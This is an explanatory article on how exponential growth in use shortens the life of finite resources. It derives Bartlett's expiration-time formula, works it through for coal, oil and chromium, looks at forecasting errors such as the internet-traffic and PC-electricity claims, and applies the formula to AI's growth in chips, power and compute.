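# How long finite resources last when demand grows exponentially, and what this means for AI's compute, chips, power and data

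## What are stocks, flows and steady exponential growth?

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a fixed percentage in each equal interval of time. American electric generating capacity grew by about 7% a year for the first three-quarters of the twentieth century. The computing used for artificial intelligence (AI) is now growing exponentially too, at a rate many times higher. When consumption of a finite resource grows exponentially, the resource runs out much sooner than its size would suggest. The physicist Bartlett (1978) set out the short calculation that shows this for fossil fuels in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, and he lectured on it more than a thousand times.

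### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity at a given moment, and a flow is a quantity per unit of time. The water in a bathtub is a stock, measured in litres. The water entering from the tap and the water leaving by the drain are flows, measured in litres per minute. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) describes stocks as the state of a system and flows as activity in it. Stocks and flows have different units, so they can't be compared directly, but dividing a stock by a flow gives a time. With the tap off, 200 litres draining at 10 litres per minute lasts 20 minutes. Claims that a mineral will last so many years at present rates of use are based on the same calculation.

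AI chips, the processors that do the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models, are a stock with a flow into it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the stock of chips sold by the time of its release had a combined capacity of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.) Part of the flow comes from Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips and, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, ships roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Chips also leave the stock when they wear out or go out of use, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract them, because deployments have grown so fast that retired chips make little difference to the total.

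*Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2009) reports experiments in which many adults, including some with strong technical training, assumed that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows. Difficulty reading graphs and lack of motivation did not explain the errors. Someone making this mistake about chips would expect the world's computing capacity to fall if shipments halved next quarter. In fact, capacity would keep growing, but more slowly, as long as shipments exceeded retirements.

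### Power and energy

Electricity's two common units are easy to confuse because they sound alike. Watts measure power, the rate at which a device uses energy, while watt-hours measure the energy it uses over a period. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity* gives the example of a 40-watt bulb that burns for five hours and so uses 200 watt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is the energy used at a rate of one gigawatt for one hour.

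A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A million chips draw about 1 GW, and a data centre housing them draws roughly twice as much, because servers, networks and the building also take power. A constant load of 1 GW uses 8,760 GWh in a year. A gigawatt is already a rate of energy use, so "1 GW per year" describes how fast a data centre's capacity is growing, not how much energy it uses. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to the peak demand of New York State.

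### Growth factor, growth constant and doubling time

Growth is linear when the same amount is added each year, which is how most people picture it. *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the opening chapter of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), describes a miser whose savings grow linearly because he hides $10 under his mattress every year. If he instead invests $100 at 7% interest, his money grows exponentially. He has $107 after one year and $114.49 after two, and the yearly addition keeps rising because the bank pays interest on a larger sum each time.

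Three numbers describe this kind of growth, and any one of them gives the other two. The growth factor, g, is the number by which the quantity is multiplied in a year: 1.07 for the miser's account. After t years a quantity that began at Q₀ has become

Q(t) = Q₀ × gᵗ

The growth constant, k, is the natural logarithm of the growth factor, k = ln g. Since g is then equal to eᵏ, the same growth can also be written

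Q(t) = Q₀ × eᵏᵗ

This second form is the convenient one for adding up use over time, as anyone must who wants to know when a stock will be gone. The doubling time, T₂, follows from asking when Q(t) reaches 2Q₀. The starting amount cancels, which leaves e to the power kT₂ equal to 2, and taking logarithms gives

T₂ = ln 2 / k ≈ 0.693 / k

Because Q₀ has dropped out, the doubling time is the same whether the quantity is still tiny or already enormous.

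The rule of 70 approximates this result by dividing 70 by the yearly percentage growth. It works because ln(1 + x) is very close to x when x is small. At 5% a year, k is 0.0488, which is close to 0.05, so the rule gives 14 years when the true figure is 14.2. The exact numerator would be 69.3, but 70 is easier to divide and makes the rule almost perfect at 2% growth.

For large x the approximation fails badly, and AI's inputs grow at rates where x is large.

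| Growth per year | Growth factor | Growth constant k | True doubling time | Rule of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 0.020 | 35.0 years | 35 years |
| 7% | 1.07 | 0.068 | 10.2 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.405 | 1.71 years | 1.4 years |
| 100% | 2 | 0.693 | 1 year | 0.7 years |
| 150% | 2.5 | 0.916 | 0.76 years | 0.47 years |
| 300% | 4 | 1.386 | 0.5 years | 0.23 years |
| 400% | 5 | 1.609 | 0.43 years | 0.18 years |

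The row for 300% can be checked without logarithms. A quantity that grows 300% in a year quadruples, so it doubles twice, once every six months. The rule of 70 gives a doubling time of about 12 weeks, which would mean nearly twentyfold growth in a year. That difference is far too large to be a rounding error.

Bartlett's formulas work at any growth rate, provided k is the constant in the exponent. The appendix to his paper defines the percentage P as 100 times k, so for fourfold annual growth P is 138.6 and the doubling time is 70 divided by 138.6, or 0.505 years. Bartlett also calls k the fractional growth per year, which is approximately right only when growth is slow. At the rates of the 1970s the difference was harmless, since 7% a year means a k of 0.068. But for an input growing 300% a year, a reader who sets k to 3 instead of 1.386 will get a badly wrong answer.

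Published growth rates come in several notations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard gives the same growth rate as 5x a year, a doubling every 5.2 months and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5. Percentages are the easiest notation to misread, because 4x a year is growth of 300%, not 400%.

Exponential growth can be slow, although newspapers use "exponential" to mean fast. *Exponential Growth and Doubling Time* (Hewitt, 2020) gives the example of a savings account at 0.5% interest, which grows exponentially but takes 140 years to double.

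### Bacteria in a bottle

Bartlett's best-known illustration shows how late a limit becomes apparent. Bacteria that divide once a minute start as a single cell in a bottle at 11:00 and fill it at noon. At 11:30, halfway through the hour, they take up about a billionth of the bottle. At 11:55 they take up 1/32 of it, or about 3%, and Bartlett asks whether an average bacterium would see any problem with 97% of the space still open. The bottle is half full only at 11:59, one doubling time before the end.

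He had in mind a real letter to a newspaper in Boulder, Colorado. Its writer said that population growth in the valley was no concern because there was 15 times as much open land as developed land. That made the valley one-sixteenth full, which corresponds to 11:56 on the bacteria's clock.

Suppose the bacteria find three more empty bottles at 11:59, quadrupling their total space. The first bottle is still full at noon, the second is full at 12:01, and all four are full at 12:02, so the discovery gives them only two more minutes of growth.

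In general, multiplying the space by M makes it last log₂ M doubling times longer, so a thousand bottles instead of one would last the bacteria until 12:10. How much time this adds depends on the doubling time. A fourfold larger resource lasts about twenty years longer if use grows 7% a year, which is enough time to build a lot, but only one year longer if use grows 4x a year.

The example assumes that the bacteria keep dividing at full speed until the last minute, which real populations rarely do. Hewitt, retelling the story in the first summer of COVID-19, remarks that the shorter the doubling time, the sooner something else ends the exponential phase. Bartlett calculated that the world's population, growing at 1.9% a year, would reach one person per square metre of dry land in 550 years, and he took this as proof that the growth must stop well before then. The bottle example shows what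 follows if growth stays steady, but it doesn't show whether growth will stay steady, which many forecasts have got wrong.

### Each doubling uses as much as all the past

Bartlett calls the bottle mathematically identical to the growing consumption of fossil fuels. This is not obvious, because bacteria only occupy their bottle, while engines use up the oil they burn. The bottle limits a growing stock of bacteria, whereas the oil supply limits the running total of a growing flow, the barrels burned per year.

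The two cases match because the running total of an exponentially growing flow doubles in the same time as the flow itself. An old story illustrates this. A king agrees to give the inventor of chess one grain of wheat for the first square of the chessboard, two for the second, four for the third, and so on. Each square takes one more grain than all the earlier squares combined, so the fourth takes 8 when the board already holds 7. By the last square, the king owes about 500 times the world's 1976 wheat harvest.

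For smooth growth the match is exact. Let use be r₀ per year today and let it have grown with constant k since the distant past. Adding up all past use gives r₀/k. Use over the next T years comes to

(r₀/k) × (eᵏᵀ − 1)

and when T is one doubling time, eᵏᵀ equals 2, so the total is again r₀/k. (Setting this expression equal to the remaining stock gives the exponential expiration time, the moment at which growing use has consumed the whole of it.) If growth was slower in the past than it is now, past use is larger in comparison and the next doubling period falls short of it.

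President Carter told Americans in April 1977 that in both the 1950s and the 1960s the world had used more oil than in all of earlier history. Bartlett pointed out that this follows from 7% annual growth, which doubles a quantity in ten years. Similarly, a forecast of his day that American demand for electrical power would double in 10 to 12 years implied that the country would use about as much electricity in those years as in the industry's whole history up to then.

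AI chips have a shorter doubling time. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At that pace, any nine months of sales add about as much computing power as all earlier sales combined, and the last two years account for 84% of the total ever sold. Epoch AI can therefore leave the early years out of its database and still cover most of the stock.

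### The units of AI's inputs

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training compute equals the speed each chip actually reaches, multiplied by the number of chips and the seconds they run, just as energy equals power multiplied by time.

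An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100. Chips differ too much to compare by number alone, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses rated speeds, and Epoch AI warns that performance in use can differ.

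A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, and is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The text people have made public is a stock of tokens, and a training run reads part of it.

Forecasters watch these quantities because AI has so far improved as they have grown. Epoch AI calls the scaling of computing, in training runs and in research as a whole, "a crucial ingredient in the improvement of AI capabilities". Anyone who projects that improvement forward is assuming that there will be enough chips, electricity and text. Chips are already in short supply, and leaders at most of the major AI companies have said publicly that they want more than they can buy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their computing faster than the world as a whole. They can do this only while others still hold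 chips that they can take over. Once the leading companies have most of the world's supply, their computing can grow no faster than chip production, and gains in capabilities and revenue could slow.

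## How long does a finite stock last when its use keeps growing?

In 1865 Britain had about 85 billion tons of recoverable coal and burned about 85 million tons a year, so at a constant rate the coal would have lasted 1,000 years. But consumption had been growing by about 3.5% a year for half a century, as the blog post *the coal question* (2012) recounts. If that growth had continued until the coal ran out, it would have lasted about 104 years. In his book *The Coal Question*, the economist William Stanley Jevons asked how long Britain could "go on rising" and refused to guess how long it could live "in a stationary condition".

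The 1,000-year figure is the coal's static lifetime, the remaining stock divided by current annual use. The 104-year figure is its exponential expiration time (EET).

### Deriving the expiration time

Let R be the remaining stock, r₀ the present rate of use and k the growth constant. After t years the rate of use is r(t) = r₀ × eᵏᵗ. Integration adds up this rate from now until time T and gives the total use, the same expression that appeared in the comparison with past use:

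C(T) = (r₀/k) × (eᵏᵀ − 1)

The stock runs out when C(T) equals R. Multiplying both sides by k/r₀ and adding 1 gives

eᵏᵀ = kR/r₀ + 1

and taking logarithms and dividing by k gives the expiration time:

EET = (1/k) × ln(kR/r₀ + 1)

The right-hand side depends on only two numbers, the growth constant k and the static lifetime R/r₀. A coal seam and an oil field with the same static lifetime and the same growth constant will last equally long, whatever their sizes.

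The quantity inside the logarithm is the factor by which use has grown when the stock runs out. Bartlett (2006) lists this factor alongside the lifetimes in a table in *A Depletion Protocol for Non-Renewable Natural Resources*. A resource that would last 200 years at the present rate of use lasts 48 years if use grows 5% a year, and by then people are using it 11 times as fast as at the start.

The EET formula assumes that consumption keeps growing at the same rate until the last unit is used, then drops to zero. Bartlett stated this assumption in 1978 and called it completely unrealistic in 2006. In the later paper he also worked out bell-shaped curves, in which production rises, peaks and declines. For a resource that would last 200 years at the starting rate of use, but whose use begins by growing 4.8% a year, one of these curves peaks in year 44 at 2.86 times the starting rate, and half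 the stock is gone by year 47. The EET formula predicts that the whole stock would be gone at about that time. In this example, the EET is a fair guide to when production starts to fall, but the resource lasts well beyond it.

When Bartlett first calculated the EET of American coal, on a new hand-held calculator, he got 44 years and did not believe it. He entered the problem again, got the same answer, and decided that the calculator was faulty, but pencil, paper and a table of logarithms also gave 44. He published the derivation in 1978 without knowing that R. T. Robiscoe had published the same equation in the same journal five years earlier, and later apologised for the oversight.

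### Counting in whole years

Textbooks often reach the result by a different route, which avoids calculus. If people use an amount U in the first year and use grows by a fraction r each year, they use U(1 + r) in the second year, U(1 + r)² in the third, and so on. Macmillan's *How Long Can a Nonrenewable Resource Last?* points out that this is the same sum as a savings account with regular deposits and compound interest. After n years the total is U × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)/r. Setting it equal to R and solving for n gives

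n = ln(1 + rR/U) / ln(1 + r)

The student guide *The Economics of Resources* applies this formula to an iron ore deposit that would last 200 years at a constant rate of use. If use grows 4% a year, the ore lasts ln 9 / ln 1.04, or 56 years.

The continuous formula, with k = ln 1.04, gives 55.6 years for the same deposit. This differs slightly from the yearly result because U is the total use over the coming year, while r₀ is the rate of use now. U is slightly larger than r₀ because use grows during the year. The exact relation is U = r₀ × r/k, and substituting this into the yearly formula gives the continuous one, so the two methods agree exactly when each uses the right measure of present use.

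### Chromium and the exponential reserve index

A year before Robiscoe's article, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) used the formula in *The Limits to Growth* to calculate an "exponential reserve index" for nineteen minerals and fuels. They used chromium as their main example because it had one of the longest static lifetimes on the list.

The world's known reserves of chromium were 775 million tonnes and mines produced 1.85 million tonnes a year. At that rate, the reserves would last about 419 years, which is their static lifetime. But consumption was growing 2.6% a year. If that growth continued, the reserves would last about 95 years, since ln(1 + 0.026 × 419) / 0.026 ≈ 95.

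Meadows and colleagues then supposed that new discoveries would multiply the chromium reserves by five. The static lifetime rises to about 2,095 years and the number inside the logarithm to 55.5, but the expiration time rises only to 154 years. The new chromium, four times the known reserves, would extend the supply by 59 years.

They also found that even with perfect recycling from 1970 onward, with no chromium ever lost, demand would exceed supply after 235 years. This is a crossing time, the time until growing demand reaches a limit. Here the limit is the entire stock, which a single year's demand would equal after ln 419 / ln 1.026 years.

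For the index itself they put the yearly growth rate, 0.026, where the continuous formula needs k, which is ln 1.026 or 0.0257. The correction changes chromium's 95 years to 96. Here are some of their other results:

| Resource | Growth in use per year | Static lifetime (years) | Exponential index (years) | Index with five times the reserves (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 4.1% | 2,300 | 111 | 150 |
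| Chromium | 2.6% | 420 | 95 | 154 |
| Iron | 1.8% | 240 | 93 | 173 |
| Aluminium | 6.4% | 100 | 31 | 55 |
| Copper | 4.6% | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Gold | 4.1% | 11 | 9 | 29 |

Coal's static lifetime is nearly ten times that of iron, but its index is only 18 years longer because coal use was growing more than twice as fast. If both reserves were five times as large, iron would outlast coal. Gold would run out so soon that growth in its use would have little time to compound, so multiplying its reserves by five more than triples its index.

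Meadows and colleagues did not think the index could determine how much of a resource people would actually have. They ran a second, more detailed model of a resource like chromium, with falling ore grades, better mining technology, rising costs and substitution by other metals. In this model, use grows exponentially at first, then slows as the price rises. Mining practically stops after 125 years, 30 years later than the formula gives, with about 5% of the original supply still in the ground. Doubling the initial reserves again adds little time, extending the 125 years to 145.

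### Oil, and how little the size of the stock matters

Bartlett's 1978 oil tables use estimates by the geophysicist M. King Hubbert. Hubbert estimated that 93.4 billion barrels remained in the lower 48 states, where production was 3.29 billion barrels in 1970. For the world, Bartlett used a remaining stock of 1,691 billion barrels and production of 16.7 billion a year. He then added more oil to see how much longer the supply would last. For the United States, he added 10 billion barrels for Alaska and a hypothetical 103.4 billion from oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated. For the world, he added 760 billion barrels of shale oil, four times Hubbert's figure. The entries below are lifetimes in years.

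| Growth in production per year | US, lower 48 states | US with Alaska and shale | World | World with shale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.4 | 62.8 | 101 | 147 |
| 1% | 25.0 | 48.8 | 69.9 | 90.3 |
| 3% | 20.5 | 35.3 | 46.5 | 56.2 |
| 5% | 17.7 | 28.4 | 36.0 | 42.4 |
| 7% | 15.6 | 24.1 | 29.8 | 34.6 |
| 10% | 13.4 | 19.9 | 24.1 | 27.5 |

World oil production grew 7.04% a year from 1890 to 1970. If use grows 7% a year, oil that would last 101 years at constant use lasts about 30, and the additional 760 billion barrels add less than five years.

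Bartlett took the Earth's entire volume, 6.81 × 10²¹ barrels, as an upper limit on its oil. That much oil would last 410 billion years at the 1970 rate of use, but only 342 years if use grew 7.04% a year. By the end, people would be burning oil about 29 billion times as fast as in 1970, and they would use up the second half of the supply in the last ten years.

The reason is that doubling the remaining stock always adds less than one doubling time. To prove it, write x for kR/r₀. Doubling R turns x into 2x, so the extra time is

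(1/k) × ln((1 + 2x)/(1 + x))

Since 1 + 2x is smaller than 2 + 2x, the fraction is smaller than 2, so the extra time is less than the doubling time, ln 2 / k. It approaches that limit as x increases. By the same argument, multiplying the stock by M adds less than log₂ M doubling times, whereas the bacteria gained exactly log₂ M doubling times when they found more bottles.

The difference lies in what has already been used. If use has always grown at the same rate, all past use adds up to r₀/k, so x is the remaining stock divided by everything used so far. The formula can then be written as

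EET = T₂ × log₂(1 + remaining stock / past use)

where T₂ is the doubling time. Doubling the original endowment, past use included, adds exactly one doubling time. Doubling only what remains adds less. A friend of Bartlett's once tried to reassure him that as much oil lay undiscovered under the United States as Americans had ever used, and that it would last another 120 years because the first 120 years' supply had lasted that long. In this version of the formula the ratio for that oil is 1, and so it lasts one doubling time, or about a decade at 7% growth.

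Bartlett's conclusion that a reliable estimate of how long a resource will last doesn't require an accurate estimate of its size holds when use grows fast and the stock is large, but not in general. In his own table, at 1% growth, the larger estimate of American oil lasts 48.8 years and the smaller one 25.0. Macmillan's example of a retirement fund is similar. Someone who has $1 million in cash that earns no interest and spends $50,000 a year has enough for 20 years, or about 17 if inflation raises the cost of living by 2.35% a year. At the same inflation rate, $2 million lasts 28.5 years.

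The growth constant k usually matters more than the size of the stock. Halving k changes the expiration time to (2/k) × ln(1 + x/2), which equals (1/k) × ln(1 + x + x²/4). Doubling the stock changes it to (1/k) × ln(1 + 2x). Halving k therefore gains more time when x²/4 is greater than x, which means x is greater than 4. This is the case when use would otherwise grow more than fivefold before the stock runs out.

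American oil at 7% growth has an x of about 2, which is below this threshold. Doubling the stock would extend its life from 15.6 years to 22.9, while halving the growth rate would extend it only to 19.7. World oil has an x of about 7, so halving the growth rate helps more. It would last 43 years with half the growth rate and 39 with double the stock. The gap is wider for chromium, which would last 143 years with half the growth rate and 120 with double the stock.

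### When use stays level or falls

The formula is undefined when k is exactly zero, because it divides by k. But as k approaches zero, the EET approaches the static lifetime R/r₀, because the logarithm of 1 + kR/r₀ is then almost equal to kR/r₀ and the k cancels. When the stock is large, even slight growth makes the EET much shorter than the static lifetime. Macmillan gives American coal a static lifetime of 250 years, but supposing its use grows only as fast as the country's population, by 0.77% a year, it lasts about 140 years.

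A negative k means that use is shrinking. A resource with a static lifetime of 100 years lasts 139 years if use declines by 0.5% a year, and 256 years if it declines by 0.9% a year. At exactly 1% a year, the number inside the logarithm reaches zero and the expiration time becomes infinite. If use declines any faster, the formula has no solution, because total future use is less than the stock and some of the resource is never used.

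The critical rate of decline is r₀/R, one divided by the static lifetime. Bartlett called production that declines at this rate "sustained availability". Total future use is then r₀ ÷ (r₀/R), which is exactly R. The static lifetime also stays constant, because the stock and yearly use shrink in proportion. A resource that starts with 100 years' supply will still have 100 years' supply after 500 years, measured at the rate of use at that time. If geologists revise their estimate of the stock, planners can calculate a new rate of decline and continue from there.

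Bartlett presents this as the closest that use of a non-renewable resource can come to being sustainable, and he calls the fairness between generations "real, but declining". For Australian coal, with a static lifetime of 110 years, production would halve every 76 years. Miners would extract half the coal in the first 76 years, a quarter in the next 76, and so on. After five centuries, annual production would be about 1% of today's. The coal would never run out, but an industry that needs a minimum yearly supply would have to find a substitute long before production fell that low.

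### The formula at AI's speeds

Bartlett's tables stop at growth of 10% a year, and AI's inputs grow far faster. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. The table shows how long stocks of different sizes would last if their use grew 7% a year or at three rates typical of AI. Those rates are 2.5x a year for the computing power of chips sold, 4x for Anthropic's spending and 5x for the training compute of leading language models.

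| Static lifetime | Lifetime at 7% a year | At 2.5x a year | At 4x a year | At 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.6 years | 2.5 years | 1.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 100 years | 30 years | 4.9 years | 3.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 years | 63 years | 7.4 years | 5.2 years | 4.6 years |
| 10,000 years | 96 years | 10.0 years | 6.9 years | 6.0 years |

If use grows 4x a year, a stock that would last a thousand years at the current rate of use lasts 5.2 years. A stock ten times as large lasts only 20 months longer. Doubling the thousand-year stock adds six months, while slowing growth from 4x to 2x a year, which halves k, makes the original stock last 9.4 years.

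These figures assume that use can keep growing until the stock runs out. A thousand-year stock runs out in 5.2 years only if people are by then using it almost 1,400 times as fast as today, and most industries would hit some other obstacle first. But training compute has grown by more than that, with the trend among the five largest models rising about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

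Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore matters more than it did for oil. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 4x to 6x a year, with 90% confidence. A stock that would last 1,000 years at the current rate of use would run out in 5.2 years if use grew 4x a year, and in 4.2 years if it grew 6x. Slowing growth from 5x to 4x would extend the stock's life by as much as making the stock 2.8 times as large while growth stayed at 5x.

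Two mistakes that hardly matter for oil become serious when use grows 300% a year. The first is to set k to 3 instead of ln 4. A growth constant of 3 means that use multiplies by e³, or about 20, every year, so the formula gives 2.7 years for the thousand-year stock instead of 5.2. The second is to put the present rate of use into the yearly formula, which needs the total for the coming year. With r correctly set to 3, this mistake gives 5.8 years.

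The other mistake is to treat last year's total as the present rate. Official statistics usually report yearly totals, and for a quantity growing 7% a year, the total for the past twelve months is only about 3% below the current rate. For a quantity growing 4x a year, it is 46% below, and the total for the next twelve months is more than twice the current rate. At 4x growth, the same stock could therefore have a static lifetime of about 1,850 years based on last year's use, 1,000 years based on the present rate, and 460 years based on next year's use.

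Suppose use quadruples every year, and an analyst divides a stock by last year's total use to get a static lifetime of 1,000 years. Use has grown since then, so at today's rate the stock would last 541 years. If use keeps quadrupling, the stock lasts 4.8 years, not the 5.2 that the 1,000-year figure implies. Adding up yearly use confirms that it lasts less than five years. If last year's use was 1 unit and the stock is 1,000 units, the next four years take 4, 16, 64 and 256 units, which leaves 660. The fifth year would need 1,024, so the stock runs out before that year ends.

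For a large stock, the mistake overstates the lifetime by only about five months, because taking the logarithm turns an error of nearly half into a small one. For a small stock, the same mistake is large relative to the time left. If an analyst divides the stock by last year's total use and enters the result, two years, as the static lifetime, the formula gives eleven and a half months, but the stock will run out in eight.

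## What goes wrong when planners quote present rates?

In the 1970s a report to the US Congress said that American coal reserves would last more than 500 years "at current levels of output and recovery". The figure was reasonable under that condition, but the government was planning to mine far more coal. Quoting a static lifetime while planning for growth makes a limit look much further away than it is. Forecasters also make the opposite mistake when they assume that something will keep growing at its current rate for years, which can make a limit look much too close.

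### Coal for 500 years

Bartlett called the sentence in the report one of the most dangerous in the literature, because newspapers and energy companies would repeat the number without the condition. One company's advertisement included the condition, saying that coal would last 200 years at the present rate of use, but it also said that power stations might raise their use from about 400 million tons a year to nearly 700 million by 1985. Other advertisements said only that there was "enough for over 500 years". An energy director at Oak Ridge National Laboratories expected coal to supply much of the country's increased energy consumption, but still said it would last 300 to 1,000 years. On 31 August 1977 a CBS reporter described the great efforts under way to mine more coal, then told viewers that estimates of how long it would last ranged from 200 years to more than a thousand.

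Anyone could have used the government's published production targets to recalculate how long the coal would last. American mines produced 0.665 billion metric tons in 1976. The Carter administration wanted a billion tons a year by 1985, which required growth of 4.6% a year from the 1976 level. The Ford administration had wanted 2.1 billion by the same date, which required 13.6%. (Bartlett rounds these rates to about 5% and "on the order of 10%".) Using Bartlett's low and high figures for the remaining coal, 340 and 1,436 billion tons, the exponential expiration times are as follows.

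| Growth in output | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 511 years | 2,159 years |
| 4.6% a year (Carter's target) | 70 years | 101 years |
| 13.6% a year (Ford's target) | 33 years | 44 years |

The targets ran only to 1985, so they don't imply that either president wanted growth to continue until the coal was gone. If output reached the target and then stayed level, the coal in the low estimate would last about 342 years under Carter's plan and 166 under Ford's. Nine years of planned growth would therefore remove about a third of the 511 years under Carter's plan and about two-thirds under Ford's.

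One advertisement claimed there were 4 trillion tons of coal, "Enough for over 500 years", while arguing that the country had to generate more energy. Bartlett worked out that this much coal would last 500 years only if output grew by no more than 0.8% a year. The 4 trillion tons were also 2.8 times his high estimate of the supply and 12 times his low one.

The same CBS programme told viewers that most experts thought oil shale could provide "more than a 100-yr supply". Hubbert estimated that 80 billion barrels of oil could be recovered from American shale with the techniques of 1965. Even the 103.4 billion in Bartlett's tables could have replaced the 1970 output of American wells for only 31 years. Americans used about twice as much oil as they produced, and at that rate the shale would have lasted about 16 years. Replacing the wells for a century while production grew 5% a year would have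 required about 8,800 billion barrels, 85 times Bartlett's figure. Higher estimates of the shale existed, and the reporter's experts may have had one in mind, but viewers heard neither the amount of recoverable oil nor a rate of use.

American coal also shows how a growth rate can mislead, even after holding for about half a century. Output grew 6.69% a year from the 1860s until about 1910. Bartlett calculated that if this had continued, the low estimate of reserves would have been used up around 1967 and the high one around 1990. Instead, output stayed near 0.5 billion tons a year until 1972, because oil and gas met the growing demand for energy.

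### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

In April 1998 a white paper from the US Department of Commerce repeated an estimate that Internet traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew about 12.5x a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko tried for more than a decade to find the claim's source. In a message to a mailing list of network engineers, *off-topic* (2010), he traced the white paper's figure to Mike O'Dell of UUNET, one of the largest carriers of long-distance Internet traffic, by way of another company's paper. But UUNET's executives had mostly meant their network's capacity rather than traffic, as Odlyzko explained in a reply on the same thread, and they had been talking only about UUNET.

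The claim had once been nearly true. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) found in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* that public Internet traffic grew about 100% a year in the early 1990s, then about a hundredfold over the two years 1995 and 1996, which means it doubled about every 110 days. Growth fell back to about 100% a year in 1997, so the Commerce Department was repeating a rate that no longer held.

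In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko tested the claim that traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic grows 16-fold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six years. The main American network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Even with a generous estimate of 500 million Internet users at the end of 2000, each would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day. Actual traffic grew a hundredfold and then doubled annually for four years, an increase of about 1,600-fold, so the claim overstated six years of growth by a factor of roughly 10,000.

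People still repeated the claim that traffic was doubling every few months. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic in 1999 was doubling every 90 days. James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and that the supply of optical fibre therefore could not meet demand within the next few years.

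In fact, capacity was growing faster than traffic. On the link between the United States and SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, traffic grew 88% a year from May 1996 to February 2001, while capacity grew 165% a year. Over the whole period, traffic grew to about 20 times its starting level and capacity to about 100 times. When the network's managers tripled the capacity of the badly congested link at the end of 1998, traffic grew faster for a short time and then returned to its usual growth rate. A company that mistook capacity growth for demand growth would have kept building for demand that didn't exist. Electricity planners run a similar risk today when speculative requests inflate the queues for grid connections.

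Odlyzko thought that the myth had "surely" helped to inflate the bubble in optical networking shares and had led to bad decisions, but he doesn't estimate how much fibre companies laid because of it. His own growth rate is also rough, since most providers kept their traffic secret. By "doubling" he means growth of anything from 70% to 150% a year, and the consulting firm RHK estimated 200%. All of these are far below the 700% to 1,500% that the popular claim required. According to CAIDA, a group that measures the Internet, it took five years for sales of equipment and bandwidth to show the true growth.

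Even at the true rate, traffic was growing too fast for the 25-year contracts that companies were still using to sell undersea cable capacity. A customer whose traffic doubles every year needs eight times as much capacity after three years, and Odlyzko suggested that these contracts were good for only about that long.

### Half the grid for computers

In May 1999 *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the quarrel that followed. Huber and Mills estimated that the Internet used about 8% of American electricity, and that computers and their manufacture brought the total to 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half the grid's electricity within a decade. They also wrote that web traffic was doubling every three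 months.

Much of the error came from Huber and Mills's estimate of present use. They assumed that a typical PC and its accessories needed about 1,000 watts. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and their co-signatories replied that a PC and monitor used about 150 watts, and that an office machine with its printer averaged only 60 over the year. Huber and Mills also overestimated the number of business PCs by a factor of two. At 1,000 watts and their figure of 12 hours online a week, the average user would need 624 kilowatt-hours a year, but they wrote "about 1,000".

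Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of American electricity, including the electricity needed to make it. He and his colleagues found that Mills's estimate for the Internet alone was about eight times too high. Mills defended his method by citing a government survey in which computers in commercial buildings alone used the equivalent of 4% of national supply in 1995. But if the Internet had been adding demand as fast as Mills claimed, total electricity use should have grown faster. Instead, growth in retail electricity sales slowed from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year afterward.

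The starting point also affects how plausible the forecast looks. The digital share of the grid would have to grow 14% a year to go from 13% to half in ten years, which is fast but not absurd. If it started at 3%, it would have to grow 32% a year.

The 8% figure still spread into reports by investment banks and gas companies, and George W. Bush used it while campaigning for president, according to the journalist Bryce in *Interactive Week*. *My new study of data center electricity use in 2010* (Koomey, 2011) estimates that data centres used about 2% of American electricity that year. NASEO, the association of state energy officials, now cites that 2% alongside the *Forbes* forecast as a warning. The comparison slightly favours the critics because the 2% excludes desktop PCs, but adding them would not bring the total anywhere near half.

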